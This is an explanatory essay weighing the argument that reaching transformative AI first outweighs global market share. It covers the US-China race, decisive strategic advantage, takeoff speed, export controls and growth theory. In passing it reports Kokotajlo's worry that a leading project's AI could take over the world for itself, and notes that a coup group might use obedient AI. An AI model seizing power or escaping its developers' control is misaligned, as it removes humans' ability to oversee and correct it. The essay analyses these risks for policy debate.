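# The argument that reaching transformative AI first makes global market share irrelevant

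## What the argument says and what it opposes

Governments and companies often describe AI development as a race between the United States and China, but they disagree about what would count as winning. The commercial view, which has guided much of White House policy since 2025, is that the winner is the country whose chips, data centres and software the rest of the world uses. Some AI developers and national security analysts instead hold the technical view that the winner is the country that first builds AI powerful enough to transform its economy and armed forces. On this view, the number of foreign customers it had the year before makes little difference.

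The powerful AI in this argument goes by several names. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human mental work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Transformative AI is a looser term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, regardless of its test scores. The frontier means the most capable systems that exist at a given time, including unreleased ones.

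### Market share as the measure of success

In September 2025 Sriram Krishnan, then the senior White House policy adviser on AI, told a conference audience that in the race with China "the metric is market share". According to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, he meant share of the whole AI stack, from chips and data centres to models and applications, and thought most of the world should run on the American stack. He suggested measuring this by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models read and produce. Axios called that aspirational, since Chinese usage in particular is hard to measure.

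David Sacks, then the president's special adviser for AI, had already said in a June 2025 speech that if American technology made up 80 percent of global compute (the computing power available to train and run AI) in five years, "that means that we won" (MeriTalk, *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*). Krishnan left at the end of June 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, but the administration kept the aim. In November it was planning to name more than two dozen companies as AI "national champions" and help them sell abroad, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'*.

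The case for caring about market share is familiar from older technologies. An installed base, meaning the customers, machines and habits already tied to one supplier, brings in money for the next generation of products and keeps that money from rivals. Krishnan defended limited chip sales to China on the ground that they give Nvidia revenue that would otherwise go to the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Customers also supply data on how a product gets used and where it fails, and they find it expensive to switch suppliers. Nvidia's chips come with mature software called CUDA, and AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) gives the weaker software around Chinese chips as one reason training a model on them costs more and takes longer.

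Another argument for the importance of market share concerns standards and politics. The White House's *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". Officials have in mind the precedent of 5G, the mobile network technology that Huawei sold around the world while American officials had no comparable package to offer. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, fear a repeat in Africa, Asia and Latin America, with Beijing exporting surveillance and censorship along with subsidised infrastructure.

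It is doubtful how far the 5G precedent applies to AI. A country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment has to use Huawei's software too, whereas an AI chip can run any developer's model. AI Frontiers cites a count of 103 models that Chinese developers produced in 2024, 100 of which were trained on American hardware. The near-monopoly in chips did not prevent competition in models. Users are even less locked in to a particular model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025) that they can mostly switch whenever a better model appears, and that AI will make switching easier.

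If that is right, market share tends to follow quality and is worth less than it was in telecoms. It could still be the most valuable thing to compete for, so the claim that something else matters far more needs a separate argument.

### The argument in five premises

Writers who reject the commercial measure seldom lay out their reasoning step by step. It comes down to five premises:

1. AI will soon speed up AI research sharply.
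2. The first country to reach that point will stay ahead long enough for it to matter.
3. The lead converts into economic and military power.
4. The leader can get the inputs it needs, such as chips, chip-making machines, energy and materials.
5. Rivals cannot stop the leader in time.

The conclusion is that customers won beforehand count for little.

The premise about research rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI, so that each advance brings the next one sooner. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called takeoff, which is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in 2026 that models now write most of the code at the major AI companies. This is some evidence for the premise but doesn't establish it, because the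 pace of research also depends on experiments, computing power and judgement about what to try. The most direct evidence comes from measurements of how much AI speeds up research, together with economic theory about whether such a loop accelerates or dies out.

A lead is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do now. Followers catch up by hiring, copying, stealing, or training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Kahl and Mitre put the best Chinese models only months behind the American ones and doubt that being first will prove decisive. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries about a runaway advantage, in which the leader uses each generation of AI to build the next and the gap grows. These positions are partly compatible, because a six-month gap is small when models improve slowly but could be enormous in the middle of an intelligence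 explosion. Today's gap in months is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the speed of improvement. Comparisons of American and Chinese models, simulations, and the history of earlier technological leads all bear on whether a lead would last.

The standard term for the step from a lead to power is decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined it in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* for "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", where "it" is whichever project or state gets there first. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that later authors use other terms for much the same idea, such as Amodei's "robust military superiority" and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's "decisive economic and military advantage". The bar is very high. Mateusz notes that the United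 States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to impose its will. Amodei evidently has a larger disparity in mind, and compares a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

The argument about market share may not require the leader to achieve world domination. A leader that could outproduce everyone else, or make its rivals' weapons obsolete, would have little reason to regret lost chip sales. Evidence against the premise would show that capability turns into output slowly, because firms and armies take years to reorganise around it, or that nuclear weapons still protect a state that has fallen behind. Studies of AI at work and technical analyses of deterrence are the places to look for it.

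The premise about inputs gets the least attention and may be the most awkward for the argument. Amodei calls chips and the tools to make them the "single greatest bottleneck" to powerful AI, and Nvidia's best chips come from the factories of the Taiwanese company TSMC. A leader that depends on foreign suppliers has to keep them willing to sell, and commercial ties are one way to do that. The premise may therefore depend on foreign relationships that the conclusion dismisses. Trade and production data show that the dependence on foreign suppliers is deep.

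Mateusz writes that rivals who see a decisive lead approaching might obstruct it, start a matching project or, in the extreme case, strike first. Researchers use game models of such contests to try to work out when each response makes sense.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 percent. They are not independent, because a faster takeoff makes a lasting lead more likely and leaves rivals less time, so the actual chance could be well above 33 percent. Still, a person can find every premise plausible and doubt the conclusion.

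Accepting the conclusion does not commit anyone to racing. Mateusz separates the claim that AI could give a state a decisive advantage from three others: that American dominance would be good, that the United States could achieve it soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying is its best option once other countries react. Zvi disagrees with putting victory over China ahead of human survival and control of the future, but he offers the argument to people who do, telling them that chip sales are the wrong measure of whether they are winning.

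Much of the disagreement is about whether AGI is near. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how official views changed between two administrations. Under President Biden, influential officials came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever got it first would gain lasting dominance. They used export controls (government limits on selling a technology abroad) to keep advanced chips from China. Under President Trump, several advisers dropped the belief that AGI was near. Krishnan, for example, dismissed it as a harmful distraction that had more or less turned out to be false. If AGI is not near, spreading American technology is the obvious thing to compete over. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise favors a long-term competition over adoption rather than a short race to AGI.

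Zvi accepts that if superintelligence is not coming soon, AI is a far more ordinary technology and "yes we want market share". But people's views on market share do not always follow from when they expect AGI. By Zvi's account, Sacks also thought AGI was likely within Trump's second term, yet he still measured victory in market share.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

"Count for little" can mean that market share has no value, that it has value only as a means of reaching the frontier, or that it matters less than the frontier.

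Few people, if any, seem to defend the claim that market share is worthless in every case. Amodei comes close when he compares selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. But he is objecting to sales to one customer, which he regards as the main threat. The general claim is hard to defend because a developer with no customers would struggle to stay at the frontier. AI companies pay for their data centres with revenue from sales and with capital from investors who expect sales.

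Treating market share purely as a means avoids the difficulty. Zvi writes that, in a world about to reach superintelligence, market share matters mostly because it funds development in the meantime. By that reasoning, a sale is worth making if the revenue advances the seller more than the product advances a rival. Selling subscriptions to an American model in Brazil would usually be worthwhile, since it brings in revenue and gives away little. Selling chips to a Chinese laboratory is harder to justify, especially if the seller could have earned the same revenue elsewhere. Zvi argues that Nvidia could have, because it could sell every chip it made to Western buyers at a profit.

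The mildest version of the argument is that market share is worth having for its own sake but matters less than leading at the frontier. Zvi also takes this position. He wants American software used as widely as possible, but wants the lead in highly capable AI "even more than that". Amodei's 2026 proposals fit here too. They reject the aim of diffusing an American stack around the world, but call for a coalition of democracies that would share chips freely among its members, spread AI's economic benefits within the group and deny the supply chain to adversaries. This version is the easiest to defend but settles the least, because the ranking matters only when the two goals conflict.

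### Market share and share of compute

Chips show most clearly how market share, which measures who made and sold the hardware, differs from share of compute, which measures who can use it. Sacks's 80 percent test counts American technology wherever it is located, so by that test a data centre in Shanghai full of Nvidia processors would bring the United States closer to victory.

Selling chips to China can raise American market share while reducing the American advantage in computing power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world has 100 units of AI computing power. The United States holds 70 and other countries hold 20, all on American chips, and China holds 10 on its own chips. American firms have 90 percent of the market, and the United States has seven times China's compute. If an American firm makes 20 more units and sells them to China, the American market share rises to about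 92 percent, but the compute advantage drops from 7 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. If the factories were already at full capacity and the 20 units had to be diverted from American buyers, market share would stay at 90 percent and the advantage would fall to about 1.7 to 1.

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China would. Unlimited sales of Nvidia's H200, then one generation behind the best, would cut the ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. The range is wide because it is uncertain how many chips China would buy and how well American developers could exploit features found only in newer chips. The estimate assumes that Chinese factories cannot meet domestic demand, so imported chips would add to the country's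 stock instead of replacing domestic ones.

Officials who speak of market share have also addressed the conflict between selling chips abroad and keeping a lead in compute. In the same speech that set the 80 percent test, Sacks asked for "a large compute differential between the United States and China". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025), Krishnan defended the 2025 chip sales partly by stressing that the chips were old and the quantities small. Renting can ease the conflict, since a foreign customer who leases time on machines in an American data centre pays an American firm without taking the machines away. But a chip's location does not by itself determine who uses it. AI Frontiers describes Chinese developers such as ByteDance and Alibaba using large numbers of American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

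How much weight each measure deserves again depends on timing. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* warns that cutting China off will push it to build its own stronger chip industry. Over 15 or 20 years, the United States could then lose both its customers and its advantage in compute. Amodei answers that China remains several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI very likely falls within those years.

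## The reasoning in the main texts

Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo worked out much of the reasoning while asking whether a single AI project could come to dominate the world. They wrote little about trade. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei later applied similar reasoning to the United States and China. Of the four, only Amodei argues directly against the idea of winning through market share, although his company wants America to export more AI.

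### Takeoff speed and the gap between projects

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether one project comes to dominate depends on how long takeoff lasts and how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts, so a lead of a few months is enough. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and perhaps none will get far enough ahead to dominate. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

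Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could dominate even in a gradual takeoff, which some people in these debates had ruled out. He borrowed a forecast from Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. In Kokotajlo's reading of history, a great power of the industrial era with a 30-year lead over everyone else could have conquered the world. The equivalent lead would be three years at 10 times the speed, or about four months at 100 times. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology, so he put the chance that some project could dominate in a gradual takeoff at 30 percent or more.

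In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, and spying, leaks and sales cut this lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress at the old pace, but if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, they equal 5 to 50 years. The error matters because his benchmark was 30 years, which a six-month lead reaches only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

Kokotajlo found a worse mistake himself. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, he writes that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every project gains 100 ideas a year, and that the leader has 300 ideas nobody else has and needs 3,000 to dominate. Its lead is three years. If research then speeds up tenfold, a follower can find 300 ideas in about four months, which is now the length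 of the lead. A three-year lead would now be enough to dominate, but the leader no longer has one. It still has to get from 300 secret ideas to 3,000, which Kokotajlo thinks is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the 20th century.

The leader's chances are better if it does most of the relevant research itself and keeps the results secret. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating on a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The second car stays three seconds behind, but the distance between them grows, which would suit the leader. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, though, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the lead in time shrinks greatly.

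*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common belief among people who expect the first superintelligence to bring dominance. They think that once AI does the research, any gap in capability can only grow. The car example shows that this could be true even if the follower stays exactly as many months behind, and that it could be false if enough research leaks out.

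Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but kept parts of it. He still thinks a lead of a few months or years would be enough if progress were that fast, and that such leads are common. He also guesses a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably dominate. When a reader suggested that research might speed up much more than spying and leaking do, he agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure it would help enough. In a gradual takeoff, then, the premise that a lead will last depends on secrecy and the leader's share of research.

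### Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, in June 2024. His discussion of China follows his argument for an intelligence explosion and mainly supports the premise that capability turns into power. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. Robots would build more robot factories, and economies might grow by tens of percent a year. He thinks a lead of one to three years would then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, and that this would be true even against a nuclear power.

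Aschenbrenner's best-known claim is that a lead of "mere months could be decisive". He calls this plausible if the intelligence explosion is rapid, because a few months might then separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. The first superintelligences might disable an enemy's forces by hacking, even before these systems were in wide use. Customers matter least in this version of the argument, since the leader would not have to wait for its economy or army to adopt the technology. It is also the most speculative version, and Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction could slow things down.

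Aschenbrenner was much less confident that the United States would keep its lead. He expected American labs to develop better algorithms, worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, but he thought China could easily steal them. He also thought China could make adequate chips with older manufacturing methods and might build power plants faster than the United States. If China stole a finished model that could do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and by taking fewer precautions it might even reach superintelligence first. He therefore argued that a country has to be first and also keep its discoveries secret, which fits Kokotajlo's correction. His most urgent recommendation was to secure the labs.

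Aschenbrenner acknowledges problems with supply and with rivals' reactions, but he does not solve them. He compares the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan to having most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960. He expects strong incentives to strike first, because states will fear that whoever is ahead will soon be impossible to catch. In response, he proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept limits on dangerous uses of AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference. But a rival has the most reason to attack shortly before that point, while it can still change the outcome.

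The case for dominance also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence can make it obey, as Amadori and colleagues point out. Kokotajlo's main worry in 2019 was that the leading project's AI would take over the world for itself, in which case the country that came first would win nothing. Aschenbrenner takes this danger seriously, and it is part of why he wants a lead of about two years. That would give the leader time to stop for, say, six months to make its systems safer. He thinks a leader only two months ahead would almost certainly race on without stopping.

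### Amodei and Anthropic on temporary leads

Amodei has been cautious about how long a lead would last. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". In January 2025, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he thought it unclear whether a world with one dominant power would last, but saw at least a possibility that it would because AI can help build smarter AI. Anthropic was bolder in a pitch deck, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. It is too soon to judge that prediction, but in May 2026 Anthropic estimated only that American labs led Chinese labs by "at least several months".

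Amodei is more confident that AI will bring power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that a weaker country could protect itself with its own drones and cyberdefences only if it had comparably powerful AI to make them good enough, so its security would still depend on how its AI compared with its rivals'. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines a data centre with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, making drones, weapons research and so on. This explains why a country would want such a data centre, but not where the factories and materials for the drones would come from.

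On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Amodei described a more modest purpose for a lead. He was not sure there would be a single critical moment, and said that "the other side is always catching up". He expected one or a few moments, or a critical window, in which AI would give some country or coalition a large security advantage. The powers would then negotiate the rules for a world with powerful AI, and he wanted democracies to negotiate from the stronger position.

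This depends much less on the premise that a lead will last. A one-year lead could be enough, as long as the agreement made during that year outlasted it. It is less clear why a rival would stick to the terms after catching up. If the purpose of a lead is to bargain, foreign customers may be useful after all, because countries that depend on American systems have a reason to side with America.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In the first, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls and stops Chinese labs from distilling American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and China does not match that year's most important advances until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington does neither. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China puts them to use faster, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, good-enough AI to much of the world.

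Anthropic's case for a lasting lead rests on compute. More compute lets a lab run more experiments, the experiments produce better algorithms, and the resulting models help build their successors. Anthropic cites an estimate that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It forecasts that this advantage would translate into a lead of one to two years. The company says the lead is much shorter now because Chinese labs smuggle chips, rent them abroad and copy American models.

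### How much follows about market share

Aschenbrenner's essay on China hardly mentions market share. He comes closest when he remarks that America will not secure peace "by just building the best AI girlfriend apps" and warns against building computing clusters in dictatorships that offer easy money. A reader can still infer from his premises that earlier sales would matter very little. A country that lost AI exports worth 5 percent of its economy, a huge amount, would make up the loss in a little over two months if its economy were growing by 30 percent a year.

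But the calculation begins after growth has taken off, so it does not show that a country can reach that point first without customers. Of these writers, only Kokotajlo tries to show that. He argued in 2019 that a leading project could "go quiet" and survive for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government. His example was DeepMind, which was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year at its parent company's expense.

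Even he was ambivalent about it, noting in the same post that a country that refuses to sell its technology earns less and so innovates more slowly. In his later review, he wrote that lost sales could shorten a lead and that data from having more users could lengthen it. Anthropic counts American companies' revenue as part of a "colossal capital advantage" over Chinese labs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a frontier developer can do without sales.

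Anthropic treats global distribution as one of four fronts in the competition, along with model intelligence, domestic adoption and political resilience. It ranks intelligence first, partly because better models win customers. But it says China could make up for weaker models by using AI more effectively at home and selling it widely abroad, and it supports the Trump administration's efforts to export American AI. This position contradicts the claim that market share is irrelevant, but is compatible with the view that market share matters less than having the most capable models.

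Anthropic also gives a reason for restricting chip sales that someone who cares only about market share could accept. If Chinese companies can meet domestic demand with American chips, China can export its own older chips. Nvidia would gain sales in China, but American suppliers might lose sales in other countries.

Amodei's scorn for spreading an American technology stack around the world is mostly compatible with his own company's position, because he objects to supplying chips outside his proposed coalition of democracies. He wants membership to be so attractive that other countries join. On the podcast, he said he would sell authoritarian states cures for diseases, but not chips or data centres. Allies matter in this plan because they make essential equipment, contribute to a common defence and help enforce the controls.

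### Ding's and Graylin's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to Anthropic about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He picks out seven assumptions that he considers unfounded. Most of the dispute is about facts, starting with when transformative AI will arrive. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Ding complains that the date has now slipped to 2028. This is a little unfair, because Anthropic expects transformative AI "to have arrived" by 2028, which is consistent with arrival in 2027. But he is right that the case for acting now is weaker if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power.

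Ding's most important disagreement is over how fast capability spreads. Anthropic says that a government could field a new military capability in weeks. Ding notes that Anthropic's source was a discussion of weapons development in Ukraine, and his own historical research suggests that technologies as general as AI take decades to spread. He also describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's sloppy work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it. Ding expects a whole economy or army to take much longer to adjust. That seems right for most organisations, but it does not rule out Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which a few systems do the damage before anyone else has adopted them.

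He also doubts that China would be better than the United States at using similar models. He writes that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. If he is right, the second of Anthropic's futures is less threatening, and the United States has less need for a long lead in models.

Ding partly accepts Anthropic's claim that if a Chinese lab had built a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, the Chinese government would have had access to it first. Chinese rules may require labs to report software vulnerabilities to the state, though he finds the rules ambiguous. He is also not convinced that such models help attackers more than defenders. His reply on distillation is weaker because it doesn't address how much Chinese labs gain from copying. He warns that broad measures against distillation could hurt American developers, and says that Anthropic is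 the wrong company to complain because it paid $1.5 billion to settle piracy claims.

Two of Ding's objections are about logic. Anthropic offers a choice between American leadership and authoritarian AI, and Ding replies that China could keep pace without repression becoming entrenched around the world. He also rejects the idea of separate American and Chinese stacks, because the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. This is at least as much of a problem for people who measure success by market share, because they have to decide which country to credit with the sale. Ding's second logical objection is to the claim that a close race makes developers less careful. He cites a theoretical model in which adding competitors sometimes makes the outcome safer. This objection concerns whether an American lead would be good for the world, not whether it would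 bring power.

A reader commented under the article that Ding had hardly considered the possibility of AI improving itself very quickly. He mentions it only briefly before turning to the OpenAI example. This gap matters because the people he is criticising think self-improvement will make AI unlike electricity.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), Alvin Graylin objects that AI development has no finish line. Graylin, a technology executive and a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, expects competitors to copy whatever the leader builds. This is a good answer to the claim that reaching AGI first settles the matter permanently, but it doesn't address the view that a temporary lead could be decisive at a critical time. Anthropic also says there is no finish line, and still wants to be 12 to 24 months ahead.

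Graylin's other claims are mostly empirical. He says that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its controls, and concludes that denying China compute does not preserve a lead. Anthropic sees a similarly small gap but blames loopholes in the controls. Graylin adds that models are becoming cheap and interchangeable, so the advantage will go to whoever uses them best. He also says AI companies talk up decisive advantage because they want lighter regulation and government money. The claim about regulation does not fit Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block dangerous models.

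His best argument is that a country's lead could disappear before it has any effect. The American military can take more than a year to certify a model for sensitive work, and a rival might catch up in weeks or months. The leader could act sooner by launching an all-out attack with an untested system, but Graylin argues that this would bring devastating retaliation. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, the analyst Dan Wang similarly argues that Chinese labs will probably follow closely behind unless the advantage is decisive immediately. Amodei does not want to attack anyone, so his plan depends on the lead working as a threat or a bargaining chip while it lasts. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China depends on this too. For either plan to work, the other side has to recognise that it is behind, believe that the leader could act on its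 advantage, and agree to terms before it catches up.

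## Growth theory: whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, considers whether the leading country in AI could come to dominate without threatening anyone, by growing faster than everyone else. He sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it. The essay is relevant to two premises of the wider argument, that a lead lasts and that it turns into power, because in his account an economic lead can widen by itself.

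### How an economic lead could widen

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative size doesn't change. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and it still would be after both had doubled.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. At present a country cannot easily turn extra output into extra workers. With such machines it could, and the new workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. The growth rate itself would then rise over time, which economists call superexponential growth. He illustrates it with this equation:

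Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k · Y0 · t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate equals k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader starts with 60 units of output, everyone else has 40, and k is 0.001 per year. The leader grows by 6 percent a year at first and the others by 4 percent.

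| Year | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |

By year 15 the leader is growing by 60 percent a year and the others by 10 percent. Less than two years later the equation gives the leader infinite output, so it can only describe the period before some limit stops the acceleration.

Like the second car on Kokotajlo's motorway ramp, the smaller economy always stays the same time behind the leader, in this case the 8 years and 4 months it takes to grow from 40 to 60. In a similar example from Davidson, an economy 50 percent larger than its rival is 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3 percent. If growth sped up until output doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would equal seven doublings, and the leader would produce 128 times as much as its rival.

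How much the leader must grow to dominate depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a more general equation in which the yearly increase in output, Y, is proportional to Y^c, and growth accelerates whenever c is above 1. Davidson's equation is the case where c is 2. If c were 1.2, the leader in the example would have to grow about 3,500-fold, rather than tenfold, to reach an 86 percent share. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that, without better efficiency, Earth has room for about a thousandfold increase in energy use and a hundredfold increase in built-up land. Weak feedback could therefore produce enormous growth but run into physical limits before any country became dominant.

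### Trade and the 50 percent threshold

The equation treats each country as a closed economy. Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If the countries producing the other 75 percent traded among themselves and everyone got the new AI at once, the feedback would favor that bloc over the United States. With the same k and 100 units of world output, the American share would fall to 10 percent in ten years.

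Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It could then turn down any trade that would make it lose its lead. He doubts that the United States could get there by making clever deals with one country at a time, because its share would shrink if the talks failed, and the other countries would know this.

He thinks an early lead in AI might raise the United States' share of world output above 50 percent, and cites Britain as a precedent. He says Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. American output is now a third of the rest of the world's combined. If that ratio rose eightfold, the United States would produce a little over 70 percent of world output. The same gain would give China two thirds.

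The comparison with Britain is weaker than it looks. Davidson puts Britain's share of world output at 1 percent in 1500 and 8 percent in 1900, but that period begins more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution. An eightfold gain over 400 years requires growing only about half a percent a year faster than everyone else. To make the same gain in ten years, the United States would have to outpace the rest of the world by about 23 percent a year. Even a threefold gain, enough to reach half of world output, would require outpacing the others by about 12 percent a year for a decade. Britain also never came close to 50 percent, so its history cannot show what happens when a country does.

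Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent, so a coalition of all six could start with a narrow majority, but not without Canada. He accepts that no country can make everything it needs, but thinks a leader could bear the temporary cost of cutting ties.

### Copying and foreign factories

Davidson finds technology diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy whatever works without repeating the leader's difficult research. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the 20th century by adopting technologies that already existed. He thinks OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. A rival can also distil a model it pays to use, or buy a robot and take it apart.

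The leader's own companies would probably help the followers. AI supplies mental work, which is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and manual labour, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI telling German workers how to use their existing machines to build better robots. Those robots would then build the next generation, also in Germany. If several American companies competed for the business, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit.

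To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that both buyer and seller wanted. The American firm gains from each sale, but foreigners also learn about the technology from it, and the firm has no reason to weigh that against its gain. A ban would reduce American revenue and might send customers to Chinese AI companies.

England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Erdil and Besiroglu report that people still frequently smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s. By the 1840s the policy looked futile and the government repealed it. An AI model is easier to guard than a loom, because its owner can keep it in a data centre and sell only its answers. But the robots and factories it helps to design are harder to guard, as looms were.

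Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop diffusion, and he is unsure whether it would make that effort. He can imagine it doing so in two situations. A small group might seize power in a coup and use obedient AI to control the economy, or the United States and its allies might extend their export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. The second situation resembles Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies.

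Kokotajlo thought this overstated the effect of copying. In a discussion with Davidson, he argued that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made the leader's research 100 times faster, a foreign company staffed by humans would still need months or years to copy a new product, which would be obsolete by then. He also expected fewer leaks once AIs replaced human researchers, because hardly any people would know the secrets and a human spy could not join a research team made up of AIs.

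Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but suspected that most diffusion comes from published results and products on sale. He also saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than imitation, since an imitator starts with clues. Kokotajlo was assuming that for months or years the leader would be the only one with superintelligence, or would at least have much better AI than anyone else, whereas Davidson assumed that followers would have powerful AI too, whether they built it themselves or bought it from the leader.

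Davidson then partly conceded the point. He estimated that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also thought four times faster and were much smarter. German companies relying on Chinese AI might well be too slow to catch up. But he expected software progress to level off eventually. Followers would then get equally good AI, perhaps years before the build-up of robots and factories was complete.

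Kokotajlo expected these stages to overlap, so that the leader would already have most of the world's useful industrial capacity by the time its rivals had equally good AI. He also expected the leader to find ways to slow its rivals down. On these assumptions, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

The answer therefore largely depends on how fast robots and factories can multiply. Davidson considers a company with $1 trillion of physical capital and a nine-month monopoly on the best AI, in a world with $400 trillion of physical capital. Over those nine months, the company's capital would grow to $512 trillion if it doubled every month, but to less than $1.7 trillion if it doubled once a year, his estimate for the period just after AGI. He later became more optimistic about the company's chances, because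 further software progress might improve its robots before the nine months began, but he would still bet against it. Nobody has built factories that reproduce like this, so the doubling times are guesses.

### Precedent and resources in space

A coalition might also hold back because of the precedent it would set. In Davidson's example, 100 people each control 1 percent of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the winners could then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer that no bloc forms at all.

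Davidson replies that a common ideology, such as democracy, could hold a bloc together, and that a single country need not worry because its government can stop part of it from breaking away. The point about a single country is convincing, but a common ideology may not be enough to reassure America's allies. The United States would have about half of the coalition's output, and once the authoritarian countries had fallen behind, its partners would depend on it not to outgrow them too.

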